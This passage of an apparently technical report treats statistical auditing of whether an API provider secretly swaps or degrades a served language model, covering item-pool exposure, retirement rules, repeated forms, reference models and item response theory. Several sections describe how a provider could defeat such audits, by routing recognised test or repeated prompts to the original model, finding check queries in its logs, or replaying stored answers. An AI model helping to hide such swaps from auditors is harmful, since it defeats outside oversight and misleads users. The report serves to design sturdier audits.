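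More information about each answer would help the auditor. Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to detect when the provider of a small classifier had reported the classifier's response to a different input. Given only yes-or-no predictions, the networks did no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.50), no matter how much data or computing power they had. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the average AUC by 0.08, and access to its last internal layer added another 0.06. The result doesn't transfer directly to text, where an answer to a different question would usually be easy to spot. But if the provider used the original model to answer the right question, a good answer would look normal.

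### When every answer comes from the original model

R²esPIR hides which questions the auditor will retrieve, but the provider still knows that all of C belongs to an audit. In a change test, it can answer all 2,000 candidate questions with the original model and serve a substitute to everyone else. It doesn't need to know which 400 the auditor will retrieve, because any sample will contain only the original model's answers. The digest proves only that the provider hasn't changed its answers since it stored them.

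Check queries are then the only defence, and in principle a strong one. If the two models give different answers to 15% of multiple-choice questions, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question, 20 check queries will expose the provider 96% of the time. But the auditor must first have obtained the substitute's answers through an ordinary account. If the provider recognised 80% of those earlier queries and sent them to the original model, the chance of detection would fall to 46%.

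The provider can also find the check queries by comparing C with its logs. If only 20 of the 2,000 candidates have reached its public API, those 20 are probably the check queries, and the provider can repeat the answers it gave before. Sending the check queries after the provider has stored its answers doesn't help, because the provider can watch for any prompt in C and send it to the original model.

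An auditor could instead build all of C from requests that users have made and agreed to share, while keeping secret which of the original answers the users also shared. Every candidate would then appear in the provider's logs, so the provider couldn't use the logs to identify the check queries. The provider's safest course would be to give the auditor the same answers it gave its users, but the auditor would learn only about the period in which those users made their requests. Godinot and colleagues suggest a more demanding alternative, in which the provider commits to a model and runs it on encrypted questions, so the auditor doesn't need a shared candidate set. For now, this takes too much computation to be practical for most models, and the auditor would still need proof that users get the same model.

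## How long does a held-out pool stay useful?

Even a pool that stays off the internet becomes less secret as the auditor sends its items to the provider. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) acknowledge this in *M-GATE* about their benchmark, which tests grammar and translation in 30 languages.

Items can leak through stored queries, publication or reported scores. A provider that stores queries has the questions but usually not the answers, and it can train on those questions even if it doesn't know which ones came from an auditor. Once items are published, anyone can see them, including developers who collect training text from the web. The provider can also learn a little from reported scores about which answers the auditor counts as correct.

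### How fast a pool runs out

An auditor who draws 200 items a week from a pool of 5,000, and never repeats one, has enough for 25 weeks. The auditor could instead draw each form afresh from the whole pool. Every item then has a 4% chance of appearing in any given week, and after t weeks the provider has seen a share of

1 − (1 − 200/5,000)ᵗ = 1 − 0.96ᵗ.

This comes to half the pool after 17 weeks, about 64% after 25 weeks and 88% after a year.

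Redrawing leaves 1,800 items unseen after 25 weeks only because the forms repeat items from earlier weeks. On average, the form for week 26 contains 128 items that the provider has seen and 72 that it hasn't. If the provider has prepared for every item it has seen, only 36% of a real decline will show in the score, and by the dilution rule the auditor will need about eight times as many items. This is the worst case, since the provider may never have looked at its logs.

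Shorter forms make the pool last longer. About 110 items are enough to detect the drop from 80% to 70% discussed earlier, and with forms of that length the pool lasts 45 weeks. Generated items don't run out in this way, although the provider can learn their templates.

The auditor has to count exposure separately for each provider, because an item sent only to Google is still new to Anthropic. If a reseller forwards its queries to the model's developer, one request exposes the item to both companies.

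### What reported scores give away

In many machine-learning competitions, anyone can download the test questions, but the organiser keeps the correct labels secret. Participants submit lists of answers and see their scores on a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a participant can use these scores to work out some of the labels. The participant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes their majority answer to each question. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random lists, the combined list would get about 57% of those labels right, but it would do no better than guessing on other questions.

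Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In the version meant for real competitions, the required margin is

s/√n,

where n is the number of labels and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two submissions. If two submissions differ in correctness on 40 of 400 questions, s is about 0.32 and the margin is 1.6 percentage points. Under exact reporting, an attack with k submissions can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). Under the Ladder, the error grows at most like the cube root of log(kn)/n, so extra submissions gain an attacker very little.

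Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect a data set that the analyst never sees. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
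4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An auditor could adapt this method by replacing the training average with the last published score, since Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from any source. The auditor would report no change in most months and publish a new score only after a clear rise or fall. The Ladder would need to be modified for this use, because it reports only improvements and would hide a decline.

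The formal guarantee requires far more items than an auditor is likely to have. With the constants in the main theorem, an auditor with a budget of five would need about 28 million items to be 95% sure that 100 answers are all within five points of the truth. The proof covers the worst case and its constants aren't optimised, so the method may work with far fewer items, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this accuracy for a pool of 5,000.

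Thresholdout and the Ladder rest on different assumptions about the adversary. Thresholdout's guarantee holds whatever strategy the analyst uses, provided they reach the held-out data only through the algorithm. An API test breaks this condition with the first query, which shows the provider a held-out question. The Ladder's guarantee allows participants to have the questions but requires that they can't find the labels by other means. This is closer to an API test, but a provider can get labels by paying experts or using a stronger model to answer the questions.

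The Ladder also works less well against someone with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, with M accounts, the Ladder needs roughly M/ε³ labels, up to a constant factor, to keep the error below ε, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many labels as one.

In most change tests, reported scores are a smaller problem than queries the provider has stored. A monthly report gives the provider only 12 numbers a year, and a provider that sent random answers to learn the labels would ruin its own score. The risk is greater if the auditor repeats the same 200 items and publishes exact scores. A provider could then change one doubtful answer, keep the rest, and see whether its score rose or fell by half a percentage point. The auditor could prevent this by not reporting small changes in the score.

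### Exposure control in computerised exams

An adaptive exam chooses each question to suit the candidate's ability. Without some limit, it would use its most informative questions again and again, and candidates could pass them on to others. In 1985 Sympson and Hetter, who worked on testing for the US Navy, proposed a limit based on the identity

P(given) = P(selected) × P(given | selected).

The exam's designers set a maximum probability that a candidate is given any particular question, say 20%. If the program would select a question for 80% of candidates, it gives the question only a quarter of the times it is selected and otherwise moves on to another. The designers simulate the exam beforehand to find how often to give each question when it is selected.

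This method adds nothing to a simple random draw, which already gives every item the same exposure. It helps more when an auditor picks items because they separate two models well, since those items would otherwise appear on almost every form.

Sympson and Hetter's limit assumes many candidates who each see a small part of the pool and share what they remember. A provider takes every test and can keep a perfect record. If an item appears on 20% of weekly forms, the provider will first see it after five weeks on average.

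### How three benchmarks protect their items

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can write programs in five obscure languages, including one in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) covers Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine. Like M-GATE, both benchmarks have to protect private items from the companies they evaluate, though none of the three is a change test.

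| | Sharma and Chopra | Burkert and colleagues | Epstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 80 problems | Examples that are not used for scoring | 30 questions |
| Private items | At least 40 new problems per refresh (planned) | 100 per language for each task | 112 questions |
| Renewal | Every six months, starting on 1 November 2026 (planned) | No rotation | Corrections and updates as rules change |
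| Legal or technical protection | Evaluators agree not to redistribute the private problems | No-training or zero-retention terms where providers offer them | Data collection refused for 25 of 28 models |

Sharma and Chopra plan to publish only overall accuracy and error types for the private problems, which limits what a provider can learn from the scores. Their no-redistribution agreement covers the people who run the tests, but the providers still receive the problems, so each private set is completely unseen only on its first run.

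They also argue that nobody has a commercial reason to train models on such obscure languages. That argument is less convincing when a provider wants to pass a particular test. The problems are also too hard to reveal most declines, since the best model solved only 11.2% of them in its best language.

Burkert and colleagues have sent the same items to providers while testing more than 50 models, and they acknowledge that this exposure accumulates. They never send the labels that mark which sentences contain errors, and they argue that a provider would need professional linguists to work these out. Withholding the labels makes accidental training on the items less harmful, but it doesn't prevent selective routing, which works without the answers.

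Epstein's design reveals more to the provider because the benchmark asks every question twice, once alone and once with the clause of the rule that contains the answer. On 37 questions, the clause states part of the answer word for word. A provider that stores both queries therefore has the question and much of the answer key.

The paper also describes some held-out questions individually. One is about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 of the 28 models gave the old rule. A provider could probably find that question in its logs and would then know which answer to correct.

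Contracts and privacy settings help only if the auditor uses them every time. Epstein sent all 112 held-out questions to Anthropic while testing three Claude models through a subscription that had no data-collection control. Epstein concludes that the questions can no longer be guaranteed to stay out of Anthropic's future training data. Even with the right terms, an outsider can't check whether a provider deletes its logs.

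### Testing a pool for wear

An auditor can look for a leak by mixing exposed and unexposed items at random in the same session. If the provider has trained on the exposed items, the model should do better on them. The provider would produce the same gap if it routed only the familiar questions to a stronger model, but not if it recognised the whole session as a test and routed every question there.

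Testing the exposed and unexposed items in the same session matters because the model may have changed since the auditor first used the exposed items. If scores on the exposed items have risen since then, the model may simply have improved, which should raise scores on the unexposed items too.

The two groups also have to be equally difficult. Epstein's comparison shows how hard this is to judge. Pooled accuracy across 28 models was 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the held-out ones, and only seven models did better on the public questions. Epstein does not treat this as evidence against contamination, because the public questions might be harder. A smaller share of them come from immunisation and screening, the easiest subject. Average scores in each subject suggest that this accounts for about one point of the 3.7-point gap.

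Chance could explain the rest. If success rates on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average success rates of two random groups of 30 and 112 questions will typically differ by about six points. A leak that raised scores on the public questions by three points could therefore easily go unnoticed.

Even when several models show the same difference in scores between two sets of questions, the difference may still be due to chance, because models tend to find the same questions difficult. Blum and Hardt saw this in a competition to predict the quality of photographs. The 50 leading submissions had slightly higher errors on the 3,600 photographs used for the public leaderboard than on the 8,400 used for the final ranking. When Blum and Hardt randomly split the 8,400 photographs in half 20 times, the scores varied enough to explain the difference. The leading submissions'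 scores also tended to rise and fall together, probably because the submissions used similar methods and failed on the same photographs.

If the auditor draws every form at random from one pool, chance alone decides which items the provider has seen, so seen and unseen items don't differ systematically in difficulty. Newly written items, by contrast, may be harder than the old ones or cover more recent events.

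A reference model that has seen neither group can correct for remaining differences. Let M be the served model, R the reference model, E the exposed items and U the unexposed ones. The estimated effect of the leak is

[s(M, E) − s(M, U)] − [s(R, E) − s(R, U)].

If the served model scores 86% on E and 78% on U, and the reference model scores 65% and 60%, the estimate is 8 − 5 = 3 points. This works only if the exposed items are easier for both models by about the same amount.

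Without this correction, an auditor needs about 230 items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the auditor has been redrawing from the whole pool for 25 weeks, every form already contains both kinds of item, and three weekly forms combined provide enough of each. An auditor who never repeats an item has to add some old ones deliberately.

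A leak may also show in how a model continues a text. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ask a model to predict a word fragment in a document, then ask again after adding excerpts from similar documents. The excerpts usually help if the model hasn't seen the document, but can make the prediction worse if the model has memorised it. The excerpts corrected two predictions and spoiled 11 in one document from a model's training data, but corrected ten and spoiled one in an unseen document. Across 11 open models, the method separated collections of seen and unseen text with an average AUC of 0.95.

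This is a strong result, but the unseen texts were all newer than the training data. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that such texts can differ from seen ones for reasons unrelated to exposure, and they call their results on commercial APIs mainly exploratory. An audit can also take up to 3,200 requests, each containing part of a test document, so using the method on secret items would reveal them.

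Epstein suggests adding a *canary string* to the file of public questions. This is a unique piece of text that a model could reproduce only if it had trained on the file. The auditor should leave the string out of API queries, since it would identify them as a test.

### When to retire an item

An auditor could keep using exposed items until a test shows that they have leaked. But showing that they are safe takes a lot of items. For a model that gets 80% right, an auditor needs about 800 exposed and 800 unexposed items to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of five points, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The test would also expose the 800 new items, which are enough for four weekly forms of 200. It is usually cheaper to set a limit on uses in advance:

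1. If the auditor has a reference model to supply the baseline, retire each item after sending it to the provider once.
2. If the model is closed and the auditor has no reference model, retire each item after two uses, one to record a baseline and one to compare with it. Each weekly form can contain 100 items on their second use and 100 on their first. The new items provide a check for leaks and become the baseline for the following week, and a pool of 5,000 lasts about 50 weeks.
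3. Retire an item immediately if anyone publishes it or its individual results, or if the rule or fact behind its answer changes. If the auditor sends it without the usual data protection, retire it for that provider.
4. Retire all exposed items if the combined sessions show a gap that neither chance nor difficulty can explain.
5. Start writing replacements before the unseen items run out. If new items take three months to write and check, and the auditor uses 100 a week, work should begin when about 1,300 are left.

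The third rule covers outdated answer keys because they can make an improved model look worse. Epstein's key for a question about rheumatic fever came from a 2017 article, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. The benchmark marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer and eight right for giving the old one. Epstein had kept the models' answers, so could correct the scores for the question when it was asked on its own without rerunning the models.

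## How much precision is lost when the items change each time?

Retiring items after one or two uses limits what a provider can prepare for, but scores then vary with the difficulty of each new set of items. The loss of precision depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the items and how much from the model's answers.

### Variation between items and between answers

Let xᵢ be the probability that a model gets item i right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the average score on n randomly drawn items, with one answer to each, has variance

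[Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)] / n.

Var(x) is the variance in the probability of success across items, and E(σᵢ²) is the average variance across repeated answers to the same item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items in a pool. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σᵢ² is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total variance comes from randomness in the answers. Asking each item twice and averaging the results cuts the total variance by a third. Asking more times can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

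An auditor therefore has to decide which question to ask:

- Has the model changed on these items? The auditor has to use the same form twice, and only the variation between answers counts as error.
- Has the model changed across the whole pool? The auditor can use the same form or different ones, and the variation between items counts as error too.

In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But each model's score on another 100 from the same source would typically differ by about five, so a gap of two is weak evidence about which model is better in general.

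If the model has not changed, the answer to both questions is no, and a repeated form gives a valid test of either. The choice matters more when the auditor finds a change and wants to say how large it is. Suppose a new version is ten points worse on hard items and no worse on easy ones. The measured decline will be two points on a form where one-fifth of the items are hard, and five points where half are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound on this kind of distortion. It also proves that a change confined to a range of difficulty with no items on the form can go undetected no matter how often the auditor repeats the form. New forms have an advantage here because each one covers slightly different difficulties.

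In all these formulas, n is the number of items the auditor drew independently. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions, but they concern only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was about three times as large as the one that ignores this grouping, which makes the test about as precise as 1,000 independent questions.

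### What repeated items gain

Suppose the auditor uses two forms of n items each that share a fraction w of their items. Every answer is right or wrong, and the success rate is about p on both occasions. Let r be the correlation between the old and new scores on the same item.

1. The average score on each form has variance p(1 − p)/n.
2. If the forms share no items, their errors are independent, so the difference between the two scores has variance 2p(1 − p)/n.
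3. If the forms share wn items, an unusually hard shared item lowers both scores. The covariance between the two averages is wr × p(1 − p)/n.
4. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which gives

2p(1 − p)(1 − wr)/n.

Take p = 0.7, n = 400 and r = 0.8. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the rule that a two-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5% has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. Applied to the formula, it gives:

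| Items repeated | Standard error | Change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| A quarter | 2.9 points | 8 points |
| All | 1.4 points | 4 points |

Repeating every item cuts the variance to a fifth of what it would be with only new items. Without repeats, an auditor would need 2,000 items per form to be as precise. Repeating a quarter of the items improves precision surprisingly little.

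These figures depend on r. When the model hasn't changed, r is the share of the variance that comes from the items, so a value of 0.8 means the model nearly always gives the same result on the same item. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) counted *flips*, which are items that one run gets right and another gets wrong, and r can be estimated from their counts. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 items, 1.3% flipped, which implies an r of about 0.97. When they compared the original with a 4-bit version, 12.6% flipped, which implies an r of about 0.74.

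Kübler and colleagues kept the randomness in the model's answers to a minimum, and r is lower at ordinary settings. Wang compared many pairs of models that answered each question once, and found that the variance of the difference on one question was usually close to p(1 − p), which makes r about 0.5 by the formula above. Wang's theoretical model gives the same value when a model is compared with itself. With r = 0.5, repeating all 400 items gives a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 1.4, and an auditor could match that precision with 800 new items per form.

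The auditor can raise r by averaging several answers to each item. In Wang's model, four answers per item on both occasions would reduce the standard error for a repeated form from 2.3 points to 1.1. For new forms, it would fall only from 3.2 to 2.6. Using the same 1,600 queries on 1,600 different items would reduce it to 1.6, so extra answers are worthwhile when the items repeat, but extra items are better when the items change. If the API returns log probabilities and the model answers in a single token, the auditor can score the probability of the right answer directly. As Miller points out, this removes the variation between answers without asking any item more than once.

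Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing it for this purpose. In the example with evenly spread items, a temperature of zero turns every item into a certain success or a certain failure. The variance of a single answer stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between items. Precision therefore doesn't improve when each form uses new items, and asking the same item again adds no information. Precision does improve when the same form is repeated, because the variation between items cancels out, but some changes can no longer be detected. If the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 60%, it is still the most likely answer, so the score at temperature zero stays the same.

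An auditor who collects repeated answers over several weeks could mistake a real change for randomness. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% to 33.70% of the variance on a creative task to differences among one model's answers to the same prompt. It warns that this share may include the effects of server load or a new API version.

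### Comparing item by item

When two forms share all their items, comparing only the total scores loses information. Kübler and colleagues use a version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The auditor counts only the items on which the old and new results differ. If the model is no worse, each of these items is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

Suppose 40 of 400 items flip, 28 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so the score falls by four points, say from 70% to 66%. If flips in either direction were equally likely, 28 or more of the 40 would go from right to wrong only 0.8% of the time, so this result is good evidence of a decline. An auditor who treated the two scores as if they came from separate test forms would calculate a probability of about 11% and probably not report a decline.

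Kübler and colleagues used this test on more than 20,000 items to detect a 0.3-point drop in the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after compressing part of its working memory. Pairing still gives a large gain on small tests. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the analyst ignores the pairing, and by about eight if the analyst uses it. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers the required difference to between two and four points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) provides extensions for comparing more than two models, which an auditor can use to monitor several versions on the same items.

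Items that never flip between right and wrong lengthen a test without adding evidence. Kübler and colleagues asked a model the same questions ten times with some randomness and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of a large benchmark but kept most of the items that flipped after the model was compressed. An auditor could use a reference model to choose items in the same way. However, the remaining borderline items would no longer represent the pool, so the decline on them would overstate the decline on all items.

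### Rotating panels

Government statisticians also have to choose between repeating a sample and replacing it. The US Current Population Survey, which produces the monthly unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, leaves it out for eight, and then interviews it for four more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a quarter of the sample is new or returning each month, and half of it was also in the sample a year earlier. The Bureau sets the sample size so that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points is significant at 90% confidence when unemployment is 6%.

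Cantwell, in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, calculates the gain for a correlation of 0.8, which is realistic for employment status. Repeating half the sample cuts the variance of the estimated change by 40%, as the overlap formula predicts. But the formula weights every item equally. If the analyst gives more weight to the repeated half, the reduction rises to two-thirds.

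For any overlap w, the best weighting replaces the factor (1 − wr) with

(1 − r) / [1 − r(1 − w)].

With a quarter of the items repeated and r = 0.8, this equals 0.5, and the standard error falls from 2.9 points to 2.3. Each repeated item counts five times as much as a new one, so the 100 repeated items carry 62.5% of the weight.

One drawback is that the weighted change no longer equals the difference between the two published scores. An auditor might report 70% in May, 68% in June, and an estimated decline of three points. Cantwell notes that statistical agencies usually require such figures to agree.

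Repeated interviews also change how people answer. Some learn that a certain answer leads to extra questions and start to avoid it. Erkens (2017) describes how the survey's estimates can depend on how many months a group has been in the sample. The official estimator combines data from successive months to reduce variance, but McIllece, in *Optimizing the Current Population Survey Composite Estimator*, finds that this introduces a persistent bias, partly because of these effects.

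Exposure is the equivalent problem in a change test, and it is worse because the provider may want to mislead the auditor. Suppose a substitute model scores ten points lower than the original, but the provider answers every repeated item with the original. If a quarter of the items are repeated, the plain average shows a decline of 7.5 points. The weighted estimate shows a decline of less than four, because it gives the most weight to the repeated items, which the provider has already seen.

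Comparing the change on repeated items with the change on new items is a weak test for leaks on forms of this size. With 100 repeated and 300 new items per form, the two estimates of the change would have to differ by about 13 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An auditor who copied the survey's rotation exactly would show the provider each item eight times. If the auditor instead retires items after two uses and repeats half of each form, a 400-item form has a standard error of 2.5 points with equal weights or 1.9 with the best weights. This design compares each form only with the one before it. If the model gets one point worse every month, no single comparison is likely to detect the decline, and after a year the current form shares no items with the original. The survey avoids this problem by bringing households back after eight months.

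### A reference model on every form

A reference model that the auditor runs privately can correct for difficulty without showing the provider anything twice. Let R be the reference model, A the old form and B the new one. The adjusted change is

[s(new, B) − s(old, A)] − β[s(R, B) − s(R, A)].

Setting β = 1 gives the plain subtraction described earlier. If the served model falls from 70% to 66% and the reference model falls from 60% to 57%, the auditor attributes three points of the served model's drop to the harder test form and one point to a change in the served model.

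Subtraction also brings in the reference model's own chance errors. If both models have similar success rates, and r is now the correlation between *their* scores on the same item, the adjusted change has variance

4p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n.

This is smaller than the unadjusted 2p(1 − p)/n only if r is above 0.5. Below that, the correction makes the estimate worse.

Regression adjustment avoids this by choosing β to suit the correlation. The best β is r times the ratio of the two models' standard deviations, and it multiplies the variance by 1 − r². The standard errors below are for two new forms of 400 items and p = 0.7.

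| Correlation between the models | Plain subtraction | Regression adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.7 | 2.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.9 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

Without adjustment, the standard error is 3.2 points. Wang's rule of thumb implies a correlation of about 0.5 for typical pairs of models, the point at which subtraction stops reducing the standard error.

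Statisticians call the adjusting variable a control variate. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses one to combine human judgements with cheaper judgements from a model. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the evaluator can reach the same precision with a fraction ρ² fewer human judgements. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses signals from auxiliary models in a similar way for mathematics.

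An auditor can improve the correlation by having the reference model answer each item many times, which costs little and is never visible to the provider. In Wang's model, if the same items are hard for both models, averaging away the reference model's randomness raises the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.71 and lowers the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.3. The randomness in the served model's own answers remains. The auditor should estimate β from earlier forms and fix it before the test, so that the choice of β can't favour a particular result.

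When both forms are random draws from one pool, the adjustment only reduces noise. But if the auditor writes new items that are four points harder for both models, plain subtraction removes all four points, while an adjustment with β = 0.5 leaves two, which look like a decline in the served model. Averaging the reference model's answers helps here too, because under the same assumptions the best β rises to 1. No choice of β helps if the new items are harder for only one model. An auditor who knows each item's difficulty in advance can use item response theory instead.

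The reference model also shows roughly how much scores move for reasons unrelated to the provider. Kaplan ran an unmodified model in every session of a fine-tuning experiment, and its scores varied by up to about three points between servers. A change of that size in a served model would not have been convincing. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from each model version, and their scores typically differed by about three points on 180 questions. The grading model caused only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so a better grader would have added little precision.

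### A bank of baseline answers

With a *bank of baseline answers*, the auditor sends many items to the API early on, stores the results, and repeats each item only once, at a time the provider can't predict. Every form then contains only repeated items, so with r = 0.8 a 400-item form has a standard error of 1.4 points. A bank of 5,000 items is enough for 12 such forms.

Each comparison is with the same original model, so a slow decline adds up and eventually becomes visible. The bank also remains useful after the provider retires that model. The statistics are the same as in Kübler and colleagues' work, which compared each compressed version with stored results from the original model. However, they were testing their own copies and had no reason to hide the items. There seems to be no published trial of a bank against a provider that resists.

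Random timing doesn't stop the provider from noticing a repeated prompt when it arrives. The provider can defeat the bank by sending every long prompt it has received before to the original model. It doesn't have to know which prompts are test items, because ordinary users seldom send the same long prompt twice, months apart.

The table gives the approximate chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, assuming 400 items per form, a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, r = 0.8 for repeated items, and a correlation of 0.7 between the reference model and the served model.

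| Design | Provider treats all queries alike | Provider answers repeated items with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| New items only | 46% | 46% |
| New items, adjusted with a reference model | 70% | 70% |
| A quarter repeated, equal weights | 53% | 36% |
| A quarter repeated, best weights | 70% | 20% |
| Half repeated, best weights | 85% | 12% |
| Bank of baseline answers | 96% | 5% |

The bank is the best design for catching careless updates, but it performs worst against a provider that checks its logs, because its power is then no higher than the false-alarm rate. With a good reference model, new items have the same power as a quarter-repeated form with the best weights, and recognising repeats doesn't help the provider. If the provider can also identify new test items, all six designs fail.

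Rewording each item before its second use would prevent the provider from recognising it by an exact match. The old and new results would correlate less closely, but even if r fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the standard error would be about 2.0 points and the auditor would still have a 79% chance of detecting the five-point fall. The auditor should first check the new wordings on a reference model, because a rewording that makes items harder would look like a decline. A provider could still find reworded items by searching its logs for requests with similar meanings, but this takes more computation and would also flag many ordinary requests.

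A provider that no longer runs the original model might replay its stored answers. Replaying is easier to detect because a real model's answers vary when an item is repeated. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.8, an unchanged model should flip on about 34 of 400 items, while replayed answers to the same prompts would produce no flips. To know how many flips to expect, the auditor must ask some items twice while collecting the baseline. The check fails if the model's answers hardly vary, and it can't detect a provider that still has the original model and uses it for the repeats.

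## How can scores from different items be put on one scale?

An auditor who knows how hard each item is can compare scores from two forms that share no items. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on one scale.

### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A language model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

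P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The probability of a correct answer, P, depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b. If they are equal, P is 50%. If θ is 1.35 and b is 0.5, the difference is 0.85 and P is 70%. For the same model on an item one unit harder, P is 46%.

The unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 70 to 30 give ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. One logit corresponds to fewer percentage points near the top of the scale. Making an item one logit harder lowers a 50% chance of a correct answer to 27%, but lowers a 95% chance only to 87%.

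This matters when an auditor uses a reference model to correct for difficulty. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on the old form and 50% on the new one, while the served model goes from 80% to 75%. By plain subtraction, the served model should have fallen to 70%, so it seems to have improved by five points. By the Rasch model, the new form is 0.41 logits harder, which should take the served model from 80% to 73%, and the improvement is only two points. (This treats all the items on a form as equally hard.)

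Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that a plain average assumes all items are interchangeable. This does little harm if every model answers the same set of items. In that case, according to Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025), abilities from the Rasch model are effectively identical to ordinary leaderboard scores. The two differ only when models answer different sets of items.

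Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter model allows for this with a *discrimination* a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Suppose a model's ability starts half a logit above an item's difficulty and then falls by half a logit. If the item's discrimination, a, is 2, the model's chance of a correct answer drops from 73% to 50%. If a is 0.4, it drops only from 55% to 50%. The same decline therefore looks larger on a form with many highly discriminating items.

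Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. An auditor who still prefers the Rasch model should at least give each test form a similar mix of high- and low-discrimination items.

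They also tried IRT as a change test, comparing a model's ability on 40 items with its stored ability. They estimated that a 40-item test on at least one of the benchmarks could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models. Of the 41 pairs it could not distinguish, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company, which are the most likely substitutes in practice. The models in these 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items, so an auditor could distinguish them by comparing their answers item by item, but this would require repeating items.

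### Linking two forms

Answers depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Software usually fixes the scale by setting the average ability of the models in a calibration to zero. If an auditor calibrates a spring form on one group of models and an autumn form on a stronger group, the autumn items will look too easy. Linking corrects for this, but the two calibrations must have something in common.

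Anchor items are one possibility. Suppose the same 20 anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 logits in the spring calibration and −0.1 in the autumn one. The auditor adds 0.3 to every autumn difficulty and ability, and the two forms are on one scale. In the two-parameter model the size of the unit can differ as well, so the link becomes

θ_spring = A × θ_autumn + B,

and the auditor chooses A and B to make the anchors match.

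*The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ten anchors, alongside 45 other items, were enough to link two tests well, but five anchors were not. In the paper's own simulations, links improved with longer tests, a higher share of anchors and more discriminating anchors. The choice among five methods of calculating A and B made little difference.

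Models that take both forms can also provide the link. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach to compare whole benchmarks. They applied the two-parameter formula to average scores, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of an item's. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They could still put the benchmarks on one scale because many models had taken several of them. They set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero, and found that using another benchmark as the reference changed the estimates very little.

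### Fixed-parameter calibration

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) uses *fixed-parameter calibration*, a standard method in educational testing, to add items without refitting all the data together. If an auditor added items every month and refitted everything each time, the scale would shift slightly with every refit, so last year's ability estimates could no longer be compared with this year's. Refitting would also take more computation as the item pool grew.

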